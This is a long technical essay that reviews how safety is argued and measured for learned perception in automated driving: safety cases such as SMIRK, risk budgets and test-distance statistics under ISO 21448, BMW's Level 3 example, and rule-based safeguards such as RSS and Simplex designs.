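Borg and colleagues claim to show sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its operating conditions, but they acknowledge several limits and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing beyond what the team put there, so the network had little chance to learn what is not a pedestrian. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature. The anomaly filter was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

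### What the process caught and what it missed

The process did improve SMIRK. A formal inspection of the requirements led to two new ones, that the detector must identify pedestrians of any size and that it must identify them whatever their appearance. The limit on false detections exposed a weakness in the detector, which, without the filter, failed to meet that limit in both internal and independent tests.

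But the filter also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and the published counts show that about 2,600 of these misses were of the construction worker. The worker appeared in roughly a third of the 92,000 images at that range, which gives a miss rate of about 8.5%. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the overall rate of 3.2% is within it. A likely reason is that the filter was trained on only three human figures, two in business or business-casual clothes and one in casual clothes.

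The per-image rate may understate the danger. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single rejection can prevent braking. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 test encounters, and SMIRK braked in all four, so the tests did not reveal this problem. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most difficult group and found that the system missed 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They did not discuss the construction worker, although the inspection had added the requirement on appearance.

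One test also used a looser limit than the requirement it checked. The specification allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of runs of five consecutive images, but the test allowed 3%. The detector missed more than once in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but violated the requirement as written.

Neither problem proves the argument-based approach wrong. Anyone can find both by comparing figures in the published case, which supports the claim that a written argument is easier to challenge than a bare score. But the SMIRK team still concluded that the system met all its requirements, despite two formal inspections, an independent verification team and a long list of required documents.

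### Flexible arguments and missing pass marks

Critics see this flexibility as the main weakness of safety cases. Two competent teams could write different arguments for the same detector, and an assessor would have no common scale for comparing them. Burton and Herd, who favour such arguments, concede that mixing numbers with qualitative reasoning often leaves it unclear how much residual risk a team has argued for, and that the answer often depends on expert judgement. Some researchers have tried to calculate an overall confidence score for an argument, but the inputs are also partly subjective.

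SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they do not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury. Showing that the detector reaches 93% therefore does not show that it is safe enough.

The other common objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. The people who write them usually want the product approved, and may look for evidence that supports the claim rather than evidence against it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

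The best-known failure of a safety case comes from aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe.

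### Arguments that must answer objections

Supporters of safety cases have responded by making objections part of the method. In Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers look for reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters. They must either refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe.

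Assurance 2.0 also limits arguments to five kinds of step. According to Chen and colleagues, engineers can make a claim more specific, substitute an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into parts, support it by calculation, or support it with evidence. They must justify each step with a separate side claim. If they divide a claim about all pedestrians into claims about adults and children, for instance, they would have to explain in the side claim why these two groups cover everyone who matters.

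The method might have exposed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. The claim would be that the system identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance, and an obvious defeater is that the anomaly filter rejects clothing missing from its training data. To refute it, the team would have had to compare miss rates for each pedestrian figure with the filter switched on, and their results already contained those rates. But the method helps only if someone thinks of the right defeater, and the people who know the system best may share the same blind spots.

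Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, still list confirmation bias as a limitation of Assurance 2.0, along with how it handles defeaters in practice and how it measures confidence. They also found no standard way to check that an argument covers all the relevant safety issues. They propose working through each phase of development under six headings borrowed from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes it harder to overlook a whole subject, although a team can still miss a hazard within one.

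Waymo published its safety case method in 2023. The top-level claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the method considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. In a separate credibility assessment, reviewers check from the top down whether the argument supports the claim, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is trustworthy. This addresses the criticism that authors assess their own work, but only if the reviewers can withhold approval. Outsiders can study the method, but they cannot check Waymo's safety case as they can SMIRK's, because Waymo has not published the full argument and evidence behind its vehicles.

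Concern about liability also discourages companies from publishing. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. If a simulated car raises such concerns, makers of real cars are unlikely to publish complete safety cases unless regulators require it.

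The evidence that safety arguments catch errors is therefore mixed and consists mainly of individual cases. SMIRK's inspection found two missing requirements. Its tests also showed that a detector produced too many false detections, although ordinary testing against a fixed limit would have shown that too. The Nimrod review and the missed construction worker show that an argument can look complete and still contain a dangerous mistake. The York group is right that a test score cannot establish safety by itself, but a safety case can't supply the pass threshold either. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so someone still has to work out how often the detector may fail.

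## The view that a risk budget can be divided among components and tested

A safety case needs a figure for how often the detector may fail, and some engineers think they can calculate it. They treat the amount of harm that is acceptable for the whole vehicle as a budget, divide it among dangerous situations, and then divide each situation's share among components. In this view, a missed pedestrian is an event with a rate, like the failure of a chip, and a component passes if testing shows that its rate is within its share.

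Werling and colleagues take nuclear power and aviation as their models. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that civil aviation engineers sort failures into five classes of severity, and that a failure with catastrophic effects must occur less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can add up such figures and see which component contributes most to the risk. A budget also gives each component a clear pass or fail. If a detector may dangerously miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 and tests show that it misses one in 3,000, it has failed, however carefully the team developed it.

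A detector's failure rate also depends on where the car drives, so the calculation needs figures for the road as well as the component.

### From accident statistics to a test distance

Annex C of ISO 21448 shows how to quantify the emergency-braking criterion described earlier, which compares false braking with the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Betschinske and colleagues report that engineers calculate the benchmark by dividing the distance all vehicles in a country drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The annex suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the criterion stricter.

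In the United States, NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019. Americans drove about 5.2 trillion km that year, so there was one such crash per 2.4 million km. The annex lets engineers adjust this benchmark with a safety factor and a factor for collisions in which the human driver ahead had a good reason to brake.

Suppose the adjusted benchmark is one event per 3.85 million km. The acceptance criterion, A, is then 1/3,850,000 per km. Engineers need a test that a car worse than this would rarely pass. They assume that false braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, so a car with rate A has a probability of e^(−A·d) of driving a distance d without one. They choose d so that this probability is no higher than α, the risk they are prepared to take of passing a car that is not good enough:

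d = −ln(α) / A

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the car must drive about 11.5 million km without braking falsely. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 500 km a day, would take about 230 days to drive that distance.

Cars that meet the criterion often fail this test too. A car that brakes falsely half as often as the criterion allows has a 22% chance of passing, and one that brakes falsely a tenth as often has a 74% chance. After a false braking event, the team has to start again, usually with a modified system. It cannot extend the test instead, because every extension gives a car that brakes falsely too often another chance to pass by luck. A team could decide in advance to allow one event, but the test would then have to cover about 18.3 million km.

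ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard uses 67%, which would reduce the distance in this example to 4.3 million km. At 99%, the distance would be 17.7 million km, about 4.2 times as far. They give this factor as 4.6, which matches a starting level of 63% rather than 67%.

A company with many cars on the road can cover such distances. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency braking system from the Chinese car maker Li Auto. A learned model decides when to brake, using the tracked positions and speeds of nearby road users. For the first 10 million km the model ran in shadow mode, in which the car recorded when the model would have braked but did not apply the brakes. Specialists reviewed every recorded trigger and found more than 100 justified ones for each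 false one. Li Auto also enabled braking in customers' cars, and the fleet drove more than a billion km in six months.

These results do not show whether the system would meet the criterion in the example, because Wang and colleagues give a ratio rather than the number of false triggers. If the model triggered correctly 1,000 times in those 10 million km, there could have been almost ten false triggers, or about one per million km, which is nearly four times the permitted rate. Shadow mode also reveals more about false alarms than about misses, because a missed hazard leaves no trigger to review.

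### Counting only the events that lead to harm

Most false braking does not cause a collision, so a criterion that treats every event as a collision is stricter than it needs to be. Annex C allows engineers to correct for this with three probabilities:

R = A / (P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(severe outcome))

R is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour, in this case false braking. Take these illustrative values:

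- **Exposure, 0.1.** In one false braking event out of ten, another vehicle is close enough behind to be in danger.
- **Loss of control, 0.5.** In half of those cases, the driver behind cannot avoid a collision.
- **Severe outcome, 0.2.** One in five of those collisions is serious enough to count towards the acceptance criterion.

Their product is 0.01, so only one false braking event in 100 leads to a collision that counts. The car can be allowed to brake falsely once every 38,500 km, and the test distance falls from 11.5 million km to about 115,000 km. The fleet of 100 cars could drive that in less than three days. But the test would still have to cover the conditions in which customers will drive, and three days cannot include both summer and winter.

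The saving depends on all three values being right. If the true values were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, a car that barely met the new limit would cause about four times as many serious collisions as the criterion permits. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula ignores the uncertainty in each probability. A cautious team could use upper bounds instead of best estimates, but it would then have to drive further.

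### Separating the trigger from the failure

Engineers can also divide the rate of the hazardous behaviour itself into how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the system fails in it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed this in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), and ISO later adopted it in Annex C. In their model, a car approaches a series of stationary objects and brakes hard when its estimate of the distance falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the stopping distance, which leaves a buffer, so a late detection does no harm as long as the car starts braking before the buffer is used up.

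The rate of dangerous failures is then the frequency of the trigger multiplied by the probability of failure when the trigger occurs. Suppose a car encounters a stopped object in its lane at most once per 1,000 km, and its risk budget allows it to miss one or detect it too late at most once per million km. The budget then allows one failure per 1,000 encounters. To show at 97.5% confidence that the car meets this limit, the team needs about 3,700 encounters without a failure. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take 3.7 million km, but the team can stage them on a test track. The team also has to estimate the frequency of encounters at 97.5% confidence, because the two 2.5% risks of error can add up to 5%.

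This gives perception its own target, expressed as failures per encounter. Developers would still have to convert this target into recall per image, which they usually measure.

False braking starts with a false prediction of a collision, but the braking software does not brake for most of these. In the example, the car is allowed to brake falsely once per 38,500 km. If the software brakes for at most one false prediction in 50, the car can be allowed one false prediction per 770 km, and testing that rate takes only about 2,800 km. But the team must also prove the one-in-50 figure, which takes 183 false predictions in a row that do not lead to braking. At one per 770 km, collecting them would take about 141,000 km of driving, which is more than the 115,000 km needed to test the false braking rate directly.

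Betschinske and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations. They suggest running the new software on recordings from older cars, which already contain many such situations. This works only if the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car would. Otherwise, the estimate may be biased, and no established method corrects for that bias.

Annex C also allows a team to divide a target between redundant channels. If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and either can brake the car, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. The team could then test each channel with a few thousand encounters instead of testing the whole system with millions. The calculation is valid only if the channels do not tend to miss the same pedestrians.

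### Objections to the arithmetic

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center want safety engineers to use numbers but think the formula in Annex C is too simple. One problem is that each probability in it depends only on the step before. In general accident data, 20% of rear-end collisions might injure someone, but many of those collisions happen at low speed in towns. The formula should instead use the share for collisions that follow sudden full braking by the car being assessed, which could be much higher.

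The formula also assumes that the harm has a single cause. Putze and colleagues describe a car driving behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. The sensors may not detect the ice, so the car does not keep a greater distance and the falling ice hits it. Or the car may detect the falling ice and start to swerve, but be unable to finish the manoeuvre because a vehicle is in the next lane. Both sequences lead to the same injuries. If engineers allow each one the whole budget, the total risk can be twice the limit, or ten times the limit with ten causes.

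Putze and colleagues therefore add up every known combination of triggering condition (T), hazardous behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E) that can lead to a harm (H):

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum is an upper limit because it counts a harm twice if two sequences occur together. Engineers can correct for the overlap, but then they have more terms to estimate.

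The sum includes only the causes that engineers have identified. If a whole car drives 11.5 million km, an unknown cause may produce a failure, which the test counts even if nobody can explain it. Tests of separate components against separate budgets don't provide this check. A team that divides the budget therefore still needs some driving with the complete car to look for causes missing from its list.

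Putze and colleagues also object that the annex treats the probabilities as "known from field data". An automated car influences many of them. A system that works only in traffic jams almost always has another vehicle close behind, so an exposure of 0.1 taken from general traffic would be far too low. A car that is routed onto motorways more often will meet more lorries. Each probability therefore needs evidence from the system in question, or a reason why general data are adequate.

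These objections do not rule out a budget, but they make it much more work to prepare. A hundredfold saving based on three round numbers is not credible until a team shows where the numbers come from. Manufacturers can also avoid this work, because the clauses of ISO 21448 on risk evaluation and test strategy allow purely qualitative assessments. Putze and colleagues leave how to obtain the probabilities to future research.

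### Ten ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing the test distance, including the ones described above. For each, they asked whether engineers can calculate the reduction, what could make the result invalid, which steps are still missing, and whether the method works without knowledge of the system's internal design. They describe their ratings as subjective.

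| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the acceptance criterion | Counts only behaviour that leads to harm | The probabilities may affect one another |
| Divide the hazardous behaviour | Measures triggers and failures separately | Older data may not fit the new system |
| Use redundancy | Gives each channel an easier target | Channels may share weaknesses |
| Accept less certainty | Lowers the confidence level or safety factor | Hard to justify |
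| Sequential testing | Evaluates the results as they arrive | Often does not shorten a test without failures |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier systems | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Drives where failures are more likely | No proven way to correct for the unusual route |
| Extreme value analysis | Estimates rare failures from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
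| Virtual road test | Reuses recordings from earlier cars | New sensors may respond differently |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Betschinske and colleagues found no published proposal to reduce test driving by accepting less certainty, but they rated the option anyway because it is so obvious.

A Bayesian method can reduce the required test distance through an assumption alone. It starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the team starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the example still requires 11.5 million km. If it starts with Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, the distance falls to 7.4 million km. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to include earlier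 knowledge.

Sequential testing has a similar drawback. It mainly lets a team continue after a failure without starting again. At 99% confidence, its shortest possible test is shorter than the standard one only if the team accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is better than required.

Extreme value analysis uses information that a count of failures discards. Engineers define a measure of how close the system came to a failure, such as braking without a reason. They fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values and use it to estimate how often the system would fail. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

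Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied the method to recordings of ordinary driving. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the resulting estimates of collision frequency agreed with accident statistics and required far less driving than a test based on counting failures. The estimates varied considerably depending on the measure of closeness.

The method could be weaker for learned perception, because it assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of common near misses. That assumption is plausible for a car that sometimes follows too closely. But a detector that mistakes an unusual shadow for a lorry might cause full braking without any milder errors beforehand, in which case the distribution would not show the risk.

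Betschinske and colleagues call extreme value analysis very promising, and they single out both it and dividing the hazardous behaviour as especially important for further research. The two lead authors have a stake in that judgement because they had already published their own proposals for both methods. Still, the team concludes that none of the ten approaches, including the lead authors' own, is both widely accepted and fully worked out. The team also found very few detailed examples of a complete calculation.

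### BMW's budget for a traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues give one of the few detailed examples of this approach, a framework for BMW's first Level 3 system that Betschinske and colleagues do not discuss. It starts with a risk limit for the whole vehicle and ends with monitoring of customers' cars. The numbers below are not BMW's real ones. Werling and colleagues chose them to explain the method and warn that they gave up some realism to do so.

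BMW sets the risk budget using a positive risk balance, which means the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each of three levels of severity, with an extra safety factor. The budget excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. In the example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before the safety factor.

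To list hazard scenarios, engineers pair each traffic situation with a dangerous response, such as driving on when a stopped car blocks part of the lane. At this stage they ignore whether the cause would be a software bug, a broken chip or a missed detection, because the injuries would be the same. For brief situations, they calculate the risk per hour by multiplying the situation's frequency by the probabilities of the wrong response, a collision and an injury.

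The result determines what the team does next. A tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the system never reacted, so the team accepts the risk. Automatic lane changes would require a lower failure rate than the planned sensors seem able to achieve, so the team removes the function. The partly blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours, and one encounter in ten would be fatal if the system didn't react. The team allows 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, so the system may fail in only one encounter in two million.

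No team could stage two million encounters, so the design has to make the target testable. BMW combines redundant sensor channels, for instance in a vote among three, so that each channel can be allowed to fail far more often than the whole system. Engineers then decide which uncertainties to measure. In the example, they measure the distance at which each channel first locates the stopped car accurately enough. The distance is more informative than a pass or fail, because a late detection can still reduce the speed of the impact.

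**Measuring the uncertainties.** The team experiments on a test track to find out which conditions change the detection distance. In an example with artificial data, 100 runs that varied one condition at a time missed the effect of the stopped car's angle. Another 96 runs that varied the conditions together found this effect and showed that it depended on the approaching car's speed. Customers' cars with older sensors provide data on how often each situation occurs, while development cars and track tests show how well the new sensors perform.

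A channel that has not failed yet does not get a failure probability of zero. Werling and colleagues add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the results, so 1,000 encounters without a failure give a probability of 1 in 1,002, or about 10⁻³. (One of their examples prints 10⁻⁴ by mistake.)

A computer simulates 100,000 random encounters with the partly blocked lane. For each one it draws a speed, a position for the stopped car, a detection distance for each channel and an error in the braking distance, and then calculates the impact speed and the probability of injury. The model includes known links between these values, such as conditions that shorten the detection distance of all the channels. In the example, the result is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe or fatal injuries per encounter, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The risk from this scenario alone is more than seven times the budget for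 the whole car.

The simulation result has a margin of error of about 19%, but this reflects only random variation in the 100,000 draws. If the team has misjudged how often cars block the lane, or how the sensors behave in low sun, the true risk can lie far outside that margin. BMW can compare some simulated encounters with the real car's behaviour, but it cannot check the final injury rate directly before release.

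In a sensitivity analysis, the team checks which inputs affect the result most. In the example, the speed of the approaching car matters most, and more precise braking would hardly help. The team rejects a lower top speed for the whole system because customers could then use it much less often, and it rejects a faster reaction to new detections because that would cause more false braking. Data from customers' cars show that drivers tend to block the lane when traffic beside it is congested, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lane.

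The team repeats these steps until the total for all scenarios fits the budget, and can move shares between scenarios within limits. If a detector falls short of its requirements, the team can enter the poorer performance into the same model and rerun the simulation to estimate how many more injuries to expect, a question ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open.

After release, engineers monitor customers' cars for behaviour that the model did not predict. In the paper's example, a team works around the clock to analyse every automatic safe stop in the fleet. If these stops cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. Engineers can also use monitoring to notice changes in traffic, including those that automated cars cause.

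### How far the BMW example supports the approach

BMW's method meets some of the objections to Annex C. It adds up the risk from all scenarios and uses data from the kind of traffic the system will drive in. It still depends on a complete list of scenarios, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method they know of can guarantee one. They rely on field data and monitoring to find scenarios missing from the list.

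The budget also fits poorly with the ASILs of ISO 26262. An ASIL does not account for how many hazards a car has or how safely people drive on the same roads, whereas a risk budget limits the total risk from all hazards. In the example, the partly blocked lane receives only ASIL B, even though the system is allowed to fail just once in two million encounters. Werling and colleagues want a future standard to link each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does for its own integrity levels. Until then, they leave software faults out of the simulation, so the calculated risk excludes them.

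The example shows that a manufacturer can take a risk budget through development and regulatory approval. But BMW's system drives only in traffic jams, where relatively few kinds of situation arise and impacts are less severe than at full motorway speed. A robotaxi in a city would need many more scenarios, including many with pedestrians and cyclists, and each would need its own data on frequency and sensor performance.

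Outsiders can check BMW's reasoning but not its result. Werling and colleagues publish the formulas, a simplified design and a worked example, but not the real risk limits, the full list of scenarios, the measured error rates, the amount of testing or the final estimate of injuries per hour. They report that the cars on the road are performing within the expected norms but give no figures to compare with the prediction.

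## The view that simpler safeguards should carry the safety load

A risk budget like BMW's needs a failure rate for every learned component that affects safety. Some engineers would rather design the car so that few learned components affect safety. They let the network drive but add simpler parts that limit, check or override its commands, and they place the safety requirements on those parts. Conventional methods are enough to verify them, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the verification.

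### Limits on steering force

Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, which pairs an ASIL D steering limiter with QM perception software, shows the approach at its best. The limiter reduces any steering command above a fixed maximum before the command reaches the motor. It needs no information about the road, so it can be a short program that engineers review line by line and test at its boundaries. The driver corrects any remaining drift.

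Developers can limit automatic braking and acceleration in the same way. But a limit only prevents the car from doing too much. It cannot make the car steer round a bend or brake for a pedestrian that the network has missed.

### Cross-checks between sensors

An emergency braking system has to be able to brake at full force, so engineers can't cap its commands, but they can check each braking request against a second sensor. If the camera's network reports a stopped car 40 metres ahead, the radar should receive a reflection from about the same place. If it doesn't, the car might brake only gently. Like any rule that requires two channels to agree, this plausibility check reduces false braking but causes more misses.

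A third channel eases the conflict. In BMW's simplified design, camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects and check whether any in the car's lane is too close for the current speed. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it, so a miss or false alarm by one channel has no effect. In one example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If the channels fail independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. A team that tested only the complete system would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to support a similar figure.

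A separate comfort channel does the ordinary driving. The emergency function overrides the comfort channel only if that channel does not respond enough to a danger, so it has no safety requirement. But the three safety channels in the example are neural networks, trained on separate datasets. Only the distance checks, the voter and the switch between channels are simple enough for the BMW team to assume that they work as specified.

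The team also cannot use ASIL decomposition to give the three networks a lower rating, because a channel with a known miss rate does not meet the safety requirement by itself. All three therefore keep the original ASIL B.

### Monitors that watch the network

Some monitors compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks too unfamiliar, as SMIRK's anomaly filter did. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, object that such detectors depend on the model and dataset and do not guarantee that a safety requirement is met. A network can also miss a pedestrian who looks ordinary, in which case the monitor may raise no alarm.

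Yang and Wang monitor the network's output instead. They write a safety rule in a formal language for describing how signals may change over time, and a tool translates the rule into a small program. Their test rule covers any object that the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stays in that area, the detector must report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

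In a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a widely used detector, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. The detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 of 100 harder runs, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the system had been tracking the pedestrian at close range before the pedestrian disappeared.

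The samples are small. With 29 of 31 failures caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If a run lasted one minute, that would mean about two false alarms an hour, and each could make the car brake hard for no reason. The test therefore does not show that false alarms are rare enough for a real car.

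The two missed failures point to a more basic limit. In both, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover such mistakes. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labeling a real pedestrian as a statue. To apply it on the road, the monitor would have to know which objects are pedestrians, and only another perception system could supply that information.

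Yang and Wang also suggest pairing a network that performs an ASIL D function with an ASIL B monitor. On BMW's reading of ISO 26262, the pairing would not justify a lower rating for the network, because neither the network nor a monitor that misses 2 of 31 failures meets the requirement alone.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other safeguards check the car's planned movement. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that test driving cannot prove planning software safe, because other road users react to the car and every software change would therefore require billions of new test miles. They propose rules that guarantee the car will never be at fault in a crash, although others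 may still crash into it.

The basic rule sets the distance to the vehicle ahead. It assumes the worst case: the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time and only then brakes. If both can brake equally hard, and the car behind takes longer to stop, the formula in the paper simplifies to this minimum gap between bumpers:

d = ρv + (v² − v_f²) / (2b), where v = v_r + ρa

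Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, a is the acceleration during that time and b is the braking rate. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 8 m/s², a car at 108 km/h (30 m/s) needs a gap of about 19 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed and about 76 metres behind a stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the response time and braking rate, because longer gaps are safer but slow traffic.

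A short program can check this rule whatever software planned the movement. But the guarantee covers only planning, and the 2017 paper deals with sensing errors separately. Oboril and colleagues, who include Mobileye engineers, write that RSS can ensure safe operation if perception is free of errors. If the stationary vehicle is 60 metres away but the perception system places it at 80 metres, the gap looks long enough and the car does not brake. If the detector misses the vehicle altogether, the program has no gap to check.

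### Fallback manoeuvres

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a series of fallbacks for when a check fails. The car first continues along the last trajectory it planned, which is enough if the failure is brief. If that trajectory is no longer safe, the car switches to a separate fail-safe trajectory, and as a last resort it makes an emergency stop. The software verifies the first two options before using them, but not the emergency stop, because the car has no other option after it.

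*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a rule-based fallback layer behind a learned planner. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. This is good evidence that simple rules can catch a learned planner's mistakes. The layer mostly stepped in when the planned path left the road or conflicted with other road users, whose positions and predicted movements it already had, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would handle objects that perception misses.

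### Without a driver to absorb the rest

At Level 3 and above, the steering limiter still prevents a violent swerve, but only the perception function can keep the car from drifting gently into the next lane.

Stopping also becomes harder to rely on. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the traffic-jam system in BMW's example stops in its lane. That is reasonable at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, but on an open motorway at night a stopped car is itself a hazard, which a monitor can create by stopping the car after a false alarm. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that chooses among several driving channels and is meant to use its escape trajectory as late and as rarely as possible. The design still depends on a sufficiently capable fallback planner, and the paper does not claim that it handles every functional insufficiency.

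The most serious difficulty is that a component that decides when to brake has to know what is on the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with perception simple enough to verify. Their safety layer has no neural network of its own and groups lidar points by geometry. An earlier analysis proves that it will detect any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings.

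The formula also gives a maximum safe speed. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the layer is certain to detect an object 1.1 metres tall from 100 metres away, but a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 20 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 20 metres from about 52 km/h. Below that speed, the car would stop for the person even if the network missed them, an assurance that no recall figure gives.

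The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It holds when the lidar works and obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic, which would include a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, as an open problem.

An earlier version of the design could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, and it treated every obstacle in view as being in the car's path. To reduce needless stops, the new version uses the neural network's estimate of the lane's position. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on network output that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer still protects against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is right. If the network misses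 an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the safety layer may treat the obstacle as harmless.

They accept this risk because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. They also treat the two errors as independent, since neither output feeds into the other. In their test, though, both outputs came from one network and the same sensor data, so a single cause could produce both errors.

### Separate channels and parallel stacks

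Mobileye agrees that distance rules do not solve perception. RSS is meant to reduce planning failures to zero, and the company handles perception separately, with one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. According to *True Redundancy*, each system builds a complete picture of the surroundings, whereas other developers often combine their sensors into a single picture. Mobileye multiplies the two systems' miss probabilities, which lets it test each system against a much easier target.

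Majority voting does not suit some decisions, because three systems may propose three different paths, such as turning left, turning right and going straight on. Mobileye therefore uses a primary system that proposes a path, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback system whose path the car follows if the guardian rejects the primary system's path. The combination goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, that happens about three times in a million, provided the failures are independent, a condition Mobileye's slides state.

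Using two sensing systems is a serious answer to the perception problem, but it no longer relies on simple safeguards, because both systems have to recognise the road and everything on it. Each also needs its own measured failure rate, as in BMW's risk budget.

The chip maker NVIDIA comes closer to the original idea. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned driving system paired with a parallel "classical safety stack". The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and driver assistance together, so the award does not show how much the classical stack contributes. The CLA's software is also driver assistance, so the driver has to deal with what both stacks miss.

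In 2026, NVIDIA announced a similar layer of rule-based functions for robotaxis, including automatic emergency braking. The layer runs on an operating system that complies with ASIL D. That rating supports the claim that a fault in one program will not spread to the vehicle's controls, but not that the car will recognise a cyclist. The safeguard layer includes its own perception, and NVIDIA's announcement gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for that perception.

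### End-to-end driving networks

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains why some companies prefer end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a driving path or steering and braking commands. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules were easier to debug but that human values were very hard to write into code. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

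The design leaves engineers fewer places to attach a safeguard. A limiter can still cap the steering command, but a distance rule needs a list of objects, which the network may not produce. In 2025 NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, said such systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers cannot verify the parts separately and then combine the results. NVIDIA sells safety products for these systems, so it gains if developers see the problem as serious.

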